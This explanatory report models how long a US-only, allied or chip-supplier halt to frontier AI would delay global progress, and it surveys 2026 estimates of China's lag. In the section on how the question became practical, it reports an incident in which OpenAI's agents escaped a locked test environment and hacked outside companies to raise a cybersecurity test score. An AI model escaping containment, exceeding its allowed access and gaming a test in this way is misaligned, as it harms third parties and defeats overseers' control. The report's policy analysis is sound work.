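# How long a US-only or allied halt would delay global AI progress

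## What a halt would stop and who might join it

A halt to frontier AI development is a government-enforced stop to building AI more capable than what already exists, while people keep using existing AI. No government has ordered one, but in 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for slower development, and more than a thousand AI company employees asked for the means to slow it. A government can stop only the developers within its reach. If the United States halted alone, developers elsewhere, especially in China, could continue and would probably reach the point where American developers stopped and then pass it. A halt that leaves some developers free to continue would only delay advances in the world's most capable AI, and the length of the delay depends on which countries take part. The groups worth comparing are the United States alone, the United States with the United Kingdom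 and the European Union, and the countries that supply advanced AI chips.

### Frontier models and what goes into them

The frontier is the highest level of general AI capability that any developer in the world has reached at a given time, and a frontier model is one at or near that level. A program that only plays chess is not a frontier model, however well it plays, because its capability is not general. The frontier includes models that a company runs internally and has never released. A ban on releasing new models would therefore not amount to a halt, because developers could keep improving their unreleased ones.

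American companies lead AI development in late 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest models, and Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI compete with them. Chinese developers come next. The AI Futures Project, a group best known for its scenarios of how advanced AI might arrive, estimates their lag at four to eight months in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of regulatory proposals.

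Building a frontier model takes compute, algorithms, data and skilled people. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, test and run models, and one frontier training effort needs many thousands of specialised chips. Algorithms are the training methods, and better ones reach the same capability with less compute. The data include text and code that people wrote and, increasingly, material that other AI models generate. Skilled people design the experiments and decide which ideas deserve a large training run, although AI now does part of this work.

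A government can control some of these far more easily than others. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt, argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that chips are the best target for control, because inspectors can detect them in large numbers and count them, and only a concentrated supply chain can make them. An algorithm is harder to contain because someone can memorize it and leave the country. Barnett and Scher concede that controlling chips may become less effective over time, as better algorithms reduce the number a dangerous model needs and more countries learn to make their own.

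### Halting, pacing and what keeps running

Pacing means deliberately keeping frontier development below its maximum speed without stopping it. Most public proposals in 2026 were for pacing, but people use the word loosely. The AI Futures Project, for example, treats a complete pause as one way to pace, so a number labeled "pacing" may describe either a slowdown or a complete pause.

The project's proposals show how close a halt and pacing can be in practice. A halt would result if the government required AI companies to spend all their compute on inference for outside customers, which means running finished models to answer customers' requests. The companies would keep earning money but could not train anything new. If the government instead lowered the minimum to 70 percent and reserved another 25 percent for safety research, about 5 percent of the compute would remain for making models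 more capable, and the result would be a rather severe form of pacing. The project also describes a gentler rule, under which companies could use AI in their own research only if the model finished training at least some months earlier, perhaps nine.

Customers could keep using existing models under any of these rules. The strict version of the halt would idle all compute that does not serve customers, including compute for safety experiments, because a regulator would struggle to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable. The AI Futures Project would like to exempt safety research but has no clean way to do so. Its pacing proposal instead makes companies publish what they do with the safety share, so a company that used that share to improve its models would pay for the work and give the results to its competitors.

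None of these rules limits how many chips a company may own. Companies could keep buying chips during a halt, though they might want fewer with no new models to train. The AI Futures Project sees this as a danger particularly for long international agreements, because progress could be extremely fast if chips pile up for years and the agreement then breaks down. Under a rule about compute, engineers could also still make existing models cheaper to run, and companies might build up training data to use after the halt.

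A halt within one country is more likely than one between rivals to stop development while everything else continues. The AI Futures Project doubts that governments could quickly set up an inference-only rule robust enough for the United States and China to rely on. It suggests that without preparation, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a time, and many users of existing models would lose access too.

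Halts also differ in how they are meant to end. A temporary halt lasts until a set date or until the government has another arrangement ready. The AI Futures Project regards its own version as a stopgap until rules exist under which training can resume. An indefinite halt lasts until somebody can show that it is safe to go on. Barnett and Scher want a temporary pause of months to years, then an indefinite moratorium that might last decades. Besides stopping development, their halt would forbid dangerous uses of existing AI systems. They think the United States could go first and use its lead to negotiate with other countries, but they do not expect a US-only halt to hold for long, because other countries would eventually advance on their own.

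### The three groups

The United States has authority over nearly every company at the frontier, the data centres on its soil, and the staff for as long as they stay, and it needs no other country's consent to use it. The AI Futures Project believes that Washington could impose pacing now with almost no preparation, though some versions might require an act of Congress. But many of the companies work through foreign subsidiaries and contractors, and Barnett and Scher list as an open question whether those structures would hinder a shutdown.

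An allied halt would also cover the United Kingdom and the European Union, which have few frontier developers. The largest is Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which has its headquarters in London, and there are smaller firms such as Mistral in Paris and Inherent Laboratories in London. Including the allies matters more because they have researchers, money and data centres, so an American company or its employees might try to continue there if only the United States had stopped.

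The chip-supply coalition consists of the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which together control the design and manufacture of advanced AI chips, the memory they use and the equipment that makes them. Any group of governments could stop the developers on its own territory, but this one could also restrict the supply of new chips to developers who had not stopped. Chips that those developers already own would keep working.

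The second and third groups only partly overlap. An allied halt would include the Netherlands, a chip supplier that belongs to the European Union, but not the suppliers Taiwan, Japan and South Korea. China is in none of the groups. Both the AI Futures Project and Barnett and Scher would prefer an agreement that included China, because it would bind the developers most likely to catch up.

### How the question became practical in 2026

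On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a locked test environment and reached the open internet. They then hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause training. Altman later said the world might have to pace AI development to give society time to harden its defences.

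A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its premise is that these companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They said they were appealing to a government because competition pressures every company and every country not to slow down alone.

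Reuters counted more than 1,100 signers of the letter on the first day. Leicht and Singer (2026) report in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that there were nearly 1,400 by the middle of September. The signers' seniority mattered more than their number. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed, and so did the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's AI division. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter as companies. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces their statements in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. He also passes on a rough count, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, that puts the signers at about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of those at Google's AI laboratory.

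The letter's signers wanted the means to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, but they did not ask any company to slow down at the time (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", citing the July incident and AI's growing part in building its own successors. He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law would otherwise prevent this. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.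 Amodei specified that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

The essay appeared on 12 September. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Altman agreed the same day that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development and promised evaluators similar access, and that Musk wrote "Dario is right".

Governments were less receptive. China's foreign ministry called the warnings fearmongering, and President Trump indicated that he was not interested, as Leicht and Singer recount. Singer suspects that China's answer reflects its rivalry with the United States more than a settled view, and could change once Chinese companies find signs of danger in their own models. On 29 September Trump met technology executives at the White House. The meeting produced a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight,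 which six companies signed, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was also considering whether to give the accord legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The United States and China did agree that month on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

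In November Amodei proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI's improvement of itself, but in the same essay he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). So the executives who did most to bring the subject into politics want something milder than a halt. Estimates for a halt are still relevant to their proposals, because a group of countries could hardly delay the frontier longer by slowing down than by stopping altogether. The estimated delay from a halt is therefore a rough upper limit on the delay from a slowdown by the same countries. In both cases, the delay is limited by how soon developers not bound by the policy would reach the next level.

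## How a delay is calculated from a lead

A halt by the leader would delay global AI progress by the length of its lead if the follower kept its old speed. If Chinese developers are six months behind, for example, the delay would be six months. Amodei used similar reasoning in a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, when he imagined a two-year American lead over China and suggested using six months of it to work on the safety of American AI systems. But there are good reasons to think that the follower would not keep its old speed after the leader stopped.

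The lag is measured while both developers are making progress, and part of the follower's progress comes from the leader. For this reason tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, ask instead how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a part built on domestic compute, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. The second part includes smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a more capable one). If the best American models stop improving, Chinese developers eventually run out of better models to distill.

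### Catch-up time and delay to a milestone

A simple model is enough to separate the effects. It does not come from any published forecast, and its round numbers are only illustrative. It has four quantities:

- *L* is the lag: how many months after the leader the follower reaches the same capability, before any halt.
- *a* is the follower's speed up to the level at which the leader stopped, as a fraction of the speed at which the frontier would have moved without a halt.
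- *b* is the follower's speed beyond that level, as a fraction of the same thing.
- *M* is the number of months the leader would have needed, without a halt, to get from that level to some milestone, such as AI that can do all AI research by itself.

Distances in the model are months of the leader's progress. When the halt begins, the follower is *L* months of progress behind, and it covers *a* of them in each calendar month. It therefore draws level after

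catch-up time = *L*/*a*

The milestone is another *M* months of progress away, which takes the follower *M*/*b* calendar months. Without the halt the leader would have arrived after *M* months, so the halt delays the milestone by

delay = *L*/*a* + *M*/*b* − *M* = *L*/*a* + *M*(1/*b* − 1)

Suppose the follower is 6 months behind when the halt begins, and the leader was 24 months from the milestone. The follower moves at three quarters of the leader's old speed until it reaches the point where the leader stopped, which takes 6/0.75 = 8 months. It then moves at half the leader's old speed, so the remaining progress takes 24/0.5 = 48 months. The follower reaches the milestone 56 months after the halt began, whereas the leader would have taken 24. The delay is 32 months, more than five times the lag.

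Most of those 32 months come from *b*. The table changes *b* and keeps everything else the same.

| Follower speed beyond the halted level (*b*) | Catch-up time | Time from halt to milestone | Delay to the milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 months | 32 months | 8 months |
| 0.5 | 8 months | 56 months | 32 months |
| 0.25 | 8 months | 104 months | 80 months |

Halving *b* from 0.5 to 0.25 adds 48 months. Halving *a* from 0.75 to 0.375 or doubling the lag from 6 to 12 months would each add only 8 months. But people argue most about the lag, probably because it is the only one of the four numbers that anyone can observe before a halt.

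One reason to expect *b* to be lower than *a* is that the follower can distil existing models, which stay in use during a halt, only until its own models are as good. After that, it has to make progress without a better model to copy. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) estimates that one leading American company's compute advantage over a Chinese counterpart may make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, which would put *b* at about 0.53. The commentary *America First* (August 2026) suggests, while acknowledging that this is speculation, that Chinese developers may be unable to take the lead if they make progress mainly by following American models. An American slowdown alone might then slow AI progress worldwide, in which case *b* would be close to zero and the delay would be very long.

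The delay also depends on how far off the milestone is. With *b* at 0.5, the example halt delays a milestone 24 months away by 32 months, but one 6 months away by 14 months. A delay figure for an indefinite halt therefore means little without its milestone. The catch-up time doesn't depend on the milestone, because it is only the period in which nobody passes the level where the leader stopped.

### When the leader starts again

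The 32-month figure also depends on the leader never restarting. The AI Futures Project points out that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent, and an American government might well do so. If the leader resumes at full speed when the follower draws level, it reaches the milestone *L*/*a* + *M* months after the halt began, instead of after *M* months without a halt. The delay is therefore *L*/*a*, or 8 months in the example, no matter how distant the milestone is or how slow the follower would have been later on.

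A leader could also resume more slowly. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants an immediate pause and an attempt to negotiate with China. If the attempt fails, Lifland wants the United States to resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China". If the leader only keeps level with the follower, the frontier moves at the follower's speed and the delay is again 32 months, this time without the leader falling behind. This estimate is too high, because each new American model would give the follower something to distill again. If this raised *b* from 0.5 to 0.8, the delay would shrink to 14 months.

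A halt with a fixed end date can last longer than the catch-up time without the follower reaching the milestone first. In the example, a 12-month halt lets the follower pass the leader in month 8. The leader restarts in month 12, regains first place in month 16 and reaches the milestone 12 months late, still well before the follower would have. Delay formulas can't determine whether the leader could tolerate those eight months in second place, which is a political and military question.

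### What constant speeds leave out

Real speeds would change over time, because AI now does part of the research that improves AI. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that progress had become drastically faster since about that summer, mainly for this reason. If so, an *M* based on the pace of earlier years is too long, and so is any delay calculated from it. The follower's research would also speed up as its models improved, though perhaps by less if it had fewer chips to run them on.

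Accelerating research also makes a measure's length a less reliable guide to the delay it causes. The clearest examples come from proposals to pace AI research rather than halt it. Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in their own research. Lifland expects such a rule to delay an AI that fully automates AI research by about 2 months, and one that automates nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. The wait applies to each new model in turn, so its effects add up, but research continues in the meantime with a model that is only slightly worse. Lifland estimates that delaying one large training run by six weeks, with the rest of the research continuing, would put off dangerous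 capabilities by only two or three days. Limits on compute can cause longer delays. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap on the compute that companies use to improve capabilities would cause a year's delay.

Outsiders estimate the lag mostly from released models, so unreleased ones can make the estimate wrong. If American companies' internal models were two months ahead of their public ones, and Chinese companies' internal models were no better than their public ones, the true lag in the example would be 8 months and the catch-up time nearly 11. Better unreleased Chinese models would shorten both. *America First* also raises the possibility that American companies publish new capabilities more slowly while their internal progress continues almost as before, which could look like a slowdown to outsiders.

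Theft could eliminate the lag. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever copies them has the model. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as China could take much or all of it by stealing weights, copying algorithms or distilling models. In the example, theft of the best weights on the first day would cut the catch-up time from 8 months to zero. An indefinite halt would still delay the milestone by 24 months, since the thief would have to make the remaining progress at its own speed. But if the leader planned to resume once the follower caught up, the halt would end the day it began. The AI Futures Project says American companies are far from secure against a state. It thinks they might even end up with a larger lead if they slowed down and used the time to improve their security, because otherwise China could obtain their most capable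 models almost as soon as they exist.

Finally, the calculation omits the chips, training data and research ideas that the leader accumulates while it waits, which may let it progress faster after the halt than before. If the leader resumed once a rival caught up and ran at 1.5 times its old speed, it would cover the remaining 24 months of progress in 16 months. It would reach the milestone on the original date, and the halt would have delayed only the steps in between.

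### A follower that slows as it catches up

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, November 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University, includes some of these effects in a formal model of two rival countries. It measures AI capability on a scale from 0, the future point when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader's speed depends on its research compute and on how much its AI helps with research. Total compute doubles every six months, but quadrupling compute only doubles the speed, so research capacity doubles every year. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to get from 0 to 1, including about 15 months for the first half of the scale.

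The follower advances in two ways:

follower's speed = own research + *δ* × capability gap

The second term is what Gan calls diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader to the follower. Each month it closes a fixed share *δ* of whatever gap remains. When the leader halts, the gap narrows and diffusion fades with it, until the follower has only its own research to rely on. If *u* is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt, and own research has a constant speed, then

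catch-up time = ln(1 + *u*)/*δ*

catch-up time ÷ lag = (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*)/*u*

Without diffusion, *u* is zero and the catch-up time equals the lag. The more the follower has depended on the leader, the longer it takes to catch up. At *u* = 3.9, when diffusion supplies 80 percent of the follower's progress, the catch-up time is twice the lag.

Gan runs this calculation backwards. The AI Futures Project had put the lag at four to eight months and guessed that China would need about a year to catch up after an American halt. Gan takes the year as given and works out how dependent the follower must be. A six-month lag requires 80 percent dependence, a four-month lag 94 percent, and an eight-month lag 58 percent. The full version of the model, in which research accelerates, gives 81 percent for the six-month lag, with diffusion closing 10.6 percent of the gap each month. Because the model assumes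 the 12-month catch-up time, it doesn't independently confirm it. It does offer a way to check that assumption, since someone could try to measure the dependence directly and compare the result with these figures.

It also allows comparisons between ways of lengthening the catch-up time. Halving the rate of diffusion, which represents better protection of algorithms, raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Two other changes represent restrictions on hardware. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter gives 13.5 months, and halving the growth of its research capacity gives 13.3.

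In the simple model's terms, Gan's follower has an average *a* of 0.5, since it covers a six-month lag in 12 months. It begins at the leader's earlier speed and slows down on the way. Gan does not report when the follower would reach the end of the scale if the leader never restarted, but the equations give about month 48, against month 18 for a leader that never halted. The delay is 30 months. Catching up takes 12 of them, and the other 18 arise because the follower then takes 36 months over a stretch that the leader would have covered in 18. Its average *b* is also 0.5. This is higher than the 13 percent of the leader's full speed at which the follower's own research runs at the same date and capability, because by the time the follower does this work, it has several years' more compute than it had at the start.

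The two models differ most over the restart. In the simple model, a leader that resumes once the follower catches up has delayed the milestone by the whole catch-up time, which is 12 months with Gan's numbers. In Gan's model, the leader's compute quadruples and its research capacity doubles during those 12 months. It then finishes in about 11 months instead of 18, so the halt delays the end of the scale by only about 5 months. Even a 36-month halt delays it by less than 22 months, and the leader still finishes before the follower, which overtook it during the halt. These results depend on Gan's assumption that companies keep buying chips at the old rate while they have no new models to train. Gan notes that slower development could change the incentive to invest. Gan also sets the follower's path in advance, so the follower cannot steal a model outright or decide to put more money into AI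 once the leader has stopped.

### Why the time to respond shrinks

Gan's main concern is an agreement under which both countries pause but one might secretly continue. If the follower breaks the agreement on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the frozen frontier. If it waits a year, it needs only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, because it has more chips by then. The visible gap in capability stays the same while it waits. A follower that already had as much compute as the leader would need 4.4 months to make up a six-month lag, so catching up can even take less time than the lag itself.

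To turn the shrinking window into a date, Gan gives each government a payoff of 2.5 for joint restraint, 3.2 for a successful secret advance, 1.0 for an open race and 0.6 for waiting while the other side advances. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the race resumes, so cheating yields either 3.2 or 1.0. It stops being attractive when the chance of detection within the window reaches about 32 percent. A shorter window requires more intensive inspection to reach that chance, but neither government will spend more on inspection than the 1.5 it gains from restraint over racing. At Gan's assumed cost of inspection, the agreement needs a window of at least 6.9 months, which it has until month 18.9. At half the cost the agreement could last until month 31.8, and at double the cost it could not start. Gan makes clear that the payoffs and the cost are invented, so month 18.9 is not a forecast of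 when a real agreement would fail. The window shrinks regardless of these values, as long as compute continues to grow.

### When slowing down at home raises the risk

Gan judges policies by the probability of a catastrophe, such as a loss of control over AI, rather than by the delay they cause. Gan assumes that existing models are dangerous, that training more capable ones adds further danger, and that safety research reduces both. If the leader proceeds at full speed, the probability that it causes a catastrophe is 75 percent, an illustrative figure from the AI Futures Project. If the follower races as well, the probability that either country causes one is 80 percent.

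A 12-month halt by the leader alone lowers the probability from 80 percent to 29 percent if the idle research compute goes to safety research. If all of that compute goes to serving customers, as it would under the strictest rule the AI Futures Project described, the probability falls to 71 percent. Most of the benefit therefore comes from using the compute for safety research.

Some forms of pacing raise the global probability of catastrophe in this model. Gan tests a ceiling on monthly risk, which slows the leader just enough to stay under it, and a rule that lets companies use only older models in their research. If the follower is ignored, these rules lower the leader's probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to 65 and 68 percent, respectively, but when the follower races, they raise the global probability from 80 percent to 97 and 87 percent. Both rules slow the leader mainly near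 the end, when models are most capable and each month is most dangerous. This gives the follower, which takes fewer precautions, time to draw close. Spreading the delay more evenly lowers the global probability to 41 percent if the leader devotes 5 percent of its compute to capability research and 25 percent to safety throughout.

The increases depend on Gan's standard assumption that the first country to reach the top of the scale ends the danger from both, for example by using its AI to stop the other's. Delay near the top is harmful in that case because it prolongs the danger. Gan also calculates what happens if each country remains dangerous until it reaches the top itself. The global probability is then 99 percent for the race, 99 percent for the risk ceiling and 97 percent for the rule about older models, so neither rule increases it. But with the 12-month halt with safety research,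 which did well in the standard case, the probability is still 94 percent, because the follower goes through the dangerous stretch with weaker precautions whatever the leader does.

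## How far behind Chinese developers are and how much they rely on American models

Estimates published in 2026 of how far Chinese developers lag American ones range from a couple of weeks to about eleven months, even though many of them cover the same few models. They differ mostly because they use different tests and define the American frontier differently. A lag of four to eight months fits most of the careful measurements up to July 2026, and the gap may have widened since then. There is good evidence that some Chinese progress depends on American developers, but only weak evidence about how much. Nobody has measured that share nearly as well as the lag.

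### How the choice of test changes the lag

American models led the Epoch Capabilities Index from 2023 to the end of 2025, and Chinese models were seven months behind on average. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, builds the index by combining results from more than 50 benchmark tests into one score. It uses item response theory, a method borrowed from school examinations, to estimate each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, so it can compare models that were given different tests.

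In a newer comparison covering January to May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were four months behind the best closed ones. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but the overall Chinese lag may differ because the comparison leaves out Chinese models that customers can use only through the developer's own service, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus.

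The comparison also shows that points can't be converted into months with much confidence, because a developer can be only a few months behind and still score far below a leader that has just improved quickly. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. Epoch AI puts the frontier's pace since September 2024 at 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points would take about seven months. The measured lag was only four months because the frontier had just risen unusually fast, from about 150 points in early November 2025 to 159 in late April.

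The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses similar statistics but adds tests that it keeps private. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated yet, on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics (CAISI 2026). The model did about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, it looked equal to American models two months old.

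That six-month difference comes from a few tests. On public problems modelled on a well-known school mathematics contest, DeepSeek V4 solved 97 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved all of them. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. On the unpublished part of the ARC-AGI-2 reasoning test, DeepSeek scored 46 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 79 percent.

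Public tests can overstate a model's ability because its developer trained toward them, or because the questions had already spread over the internet. Easy tests can't separate models that all score near 100 percent. The researcher Gavin Leech, writing before the strongest Chinese models of 2026 were released, suggested that Chinese models might also generalise less well to tasks they have not seen, and mentioned an older one, Yi, that did worse on new questions. CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China, and outsiders cannot rerun its private tests. But it committed to its list of benchmarks before it saw any results.

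CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag. This Chinese model from June 2026 matched the six-month-old GPT-5.2 overall and Anthropic's four-month-old Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity. Z.ai had placed the model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, which would put it no more than two months behind, but on PortBench it scored well below even Opus 4.6. The AI Futures Project's range of four to eight months covers all the independent results for these two models, but neither developer's own results.

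### Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which had 2.8 trillion weights and was by far the largest open-weight model at the time. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted it with the estimates of a six-to-twelve-month lead that had comforted American executives and officials. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had caught up and that the old assumption of a six-to-eight-month gap no longer held. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* includes his view, but its headline puts the remaining gap at a "couple of weeks".

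Moonshot's Kimi K3 came third on the testing firm Artificial Analysis' overall index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On the firm's new benchmark of office work, K3 was second only to Fable 5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026). The data for that benchmark are entirely private, so training toward public tests can't explain all of K3's success. K3 also took first place in a contest where people vote on the web pages that models build. But it solved only about 39 percent of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, an expert-level mathematics benchmark, while some American models solved close to 90 percent, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*.

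K3 was also weak in cybersecurity. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American testing institutes gave K3 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript and asked it to build attacks. K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, while the best American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. In a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. The institutes did not convert these results into a lag in months.

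*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) converts K3's overall scores into months in several ways, with very different results. The backward-looking lag is the time since American models first reached the score that the best Chinese model has now. The forward-looking lag is the time a Chinese developer will need to match the best American model, for which scaling01 chose Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced that model on 7 April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations.

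| What the lag measures | Index and method | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Time since American models had K3's score | Artificial Analysis, nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Time since American models had K3's score | Artificial Analysis, trend lines | 2.9 months |
| Time since American models had K3's score | Epoch, nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Time since American models had K3's score | Epoch, trend lines | 6.1 months |
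| Time from Mythos Preview to a Moonshot model as good | Epoch, Moonshot's trend | 8.6 months |
| Time from Mythos Preview to any Chinese model as good | Epoch, Chinese trend | 11 months |

scaling01 prefers Epoch's index to that of Artificial Analysis, which sets its weights by hand and gives 58 percent of them to agents and short coding problems. In scaling01's view this measures everyday usefulness more than general capability. That is a fair reason for anyone who wants to know the overall lag. It is less compelling for someone who wants to know how quickly Chinese developers could carry on alone, since coding is a large part of AI research. K3 was level with Fable 5 at writing kernels, the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently, and faster kernels mean faster experiments.

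The last two rows are forecasts. They use an estimated score for Mythos Preview because Anthropic published only its own version of the index. Both forecasts count from April and imply that a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview five to eight months after K3's announcement in July.

The forward-looking lag is more relevant to a halt, because Chinese developers would have to cover the remaining distance at their own speed. The forward-looking and backward-looking lags would be equal if both countries progressed at the same steady pace. In scaling01's data, American scores on Epoch's index rise faster, so the backward-looking lag understates how long catching up would take. Even the forward-looking figures assume that Chinese developers continue to get as much help from American ones as before.

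Release dates can also understate the lead. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, and counting from that date would add six weeks to both forecasts. scaling01 also suspects that American companies test their models for safety much more thoroughly before release, which could add another month.

The K3 score that scaling01 used from Epoch's index, 155.5 points, was preliminary. In October the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank on technology and national security, put K3 at 158 and Fable 5 at 163 in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. That five-point gap equals about four months of progress at the frontier's usual pace, so the later scores give much the same lag. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *On Kimi K3* that the preliminary score was exactly on the existing Chinese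 trend line. On that evidence, K3 was a good model that arrived roughly on schedule and did not erase the American lead.

### The gap since the summer

By December the Artificial Analysis index had no Chinese model in its top ten. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked twelfth with a score of 47, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 (祁 2026, *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, "Why are American models ahead again?"). 祁, a Chinese AI entrepreneur, points out that Artificial Analysis made its index harder at the end of October, with more private tests and more demanding work in software and science. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth on the old version, so part of its fall reflects a gap that the old tests had missed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had also all released new models in November, and any follower looks further behind just after the leaders' releases.

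In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months because of export controls, a Chinese chip industry that is still maturing, and a crackdown on distillation. That would be only slightly more than CAISI measured in April. In July, scaling01 had guessed that the lag was already longer than it looked, because Anthropic and OpenAI had presumably finished much stronger models and were holding them back. The American lead in the December ranking is what one would expect if that guess was right, although the new tests make it hard to be sure.

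A given lag in months also means a larger gap in ability when progress is faster. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that the length of the tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and counts the tasks that a model completes half the time. At that rate, a six-month lag is about 1.7 doublings, so the leader's models can handle tasks 3.2 times as long as the follower's. The factor is 2.2 for a four-month lag and 4.7 for an eight-month lag. If the best American model manages tasks of 27 hours, a model six months behind manages tasks of about eight and a half. METR's tasks are mostly software work, and the calculation assumes that Chinese models follow the same curve with a delay, so it is only a rough guide to other abilities.

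### What Chinese developers get from the United States

Besides distillation, espionage and smuggled chips, tilmanr and Schaeffer list three ways China gains AI capability from the US: Chinese companies buy training environments, researchers return to China, and Chinese developers use American models to help with their own work. A halt would quickly cut off some of these and barely affect others.

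To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions or tasks, keeps the best answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. The stronger model can also grade the weaker one's answers. During a halt, the benefit would probably fade before Chinese models caught up, because a distilled model usually remains somewhat worse than the one it learned from. Developers also need access to the model they are distilling. If the best American models were still internal when the halt began, as Mythos Preview was in March 2026, when only its testers at Anthropic could use it, distillation could take Chinese developers only as far as the best model they could query.

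The supply of American algorithms to copy would run out more gradually. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several other companies built their own within months. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), which gives both examples, suggests that a breakthrough helps competitors partly by proving that something is possible, which encourages them to try it too. During a halt, unpublished American methods could still leak through gossip and job changes, but American companies would no longer show that new advances are possible. If these two examples are typical, Chinese developers would, within about a year, have copied most of what they could.

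Espionage could give Chinese developers the same stock of methods, plus the weights of unreleased models. It could help them at any point in the halt, but only until they reached the level where the Americans stopped. Chinese engineers who use American models to write code or plan experiments could keep doing so for as long as they had access. But those models would stop improving, and would be of little use once Chinese models were equally good.

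A training environment is a practice task with an automatic check, such as a software project with a bug and a program that tests whether the model has fixed it. The model tries many times and learns from the attempts that pass. This training does not need a stronger model to copy, so it could take a Chinese model past the level where American developers stopped. A halt would also leave companies that sell these environments with few American customers, which would give them a reason to look for buyers abroad unless the government forbade it.

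A ban on training new models in the United States would not stop chip smuggling either, and chips that have reached China can be used to train models of any capability level.

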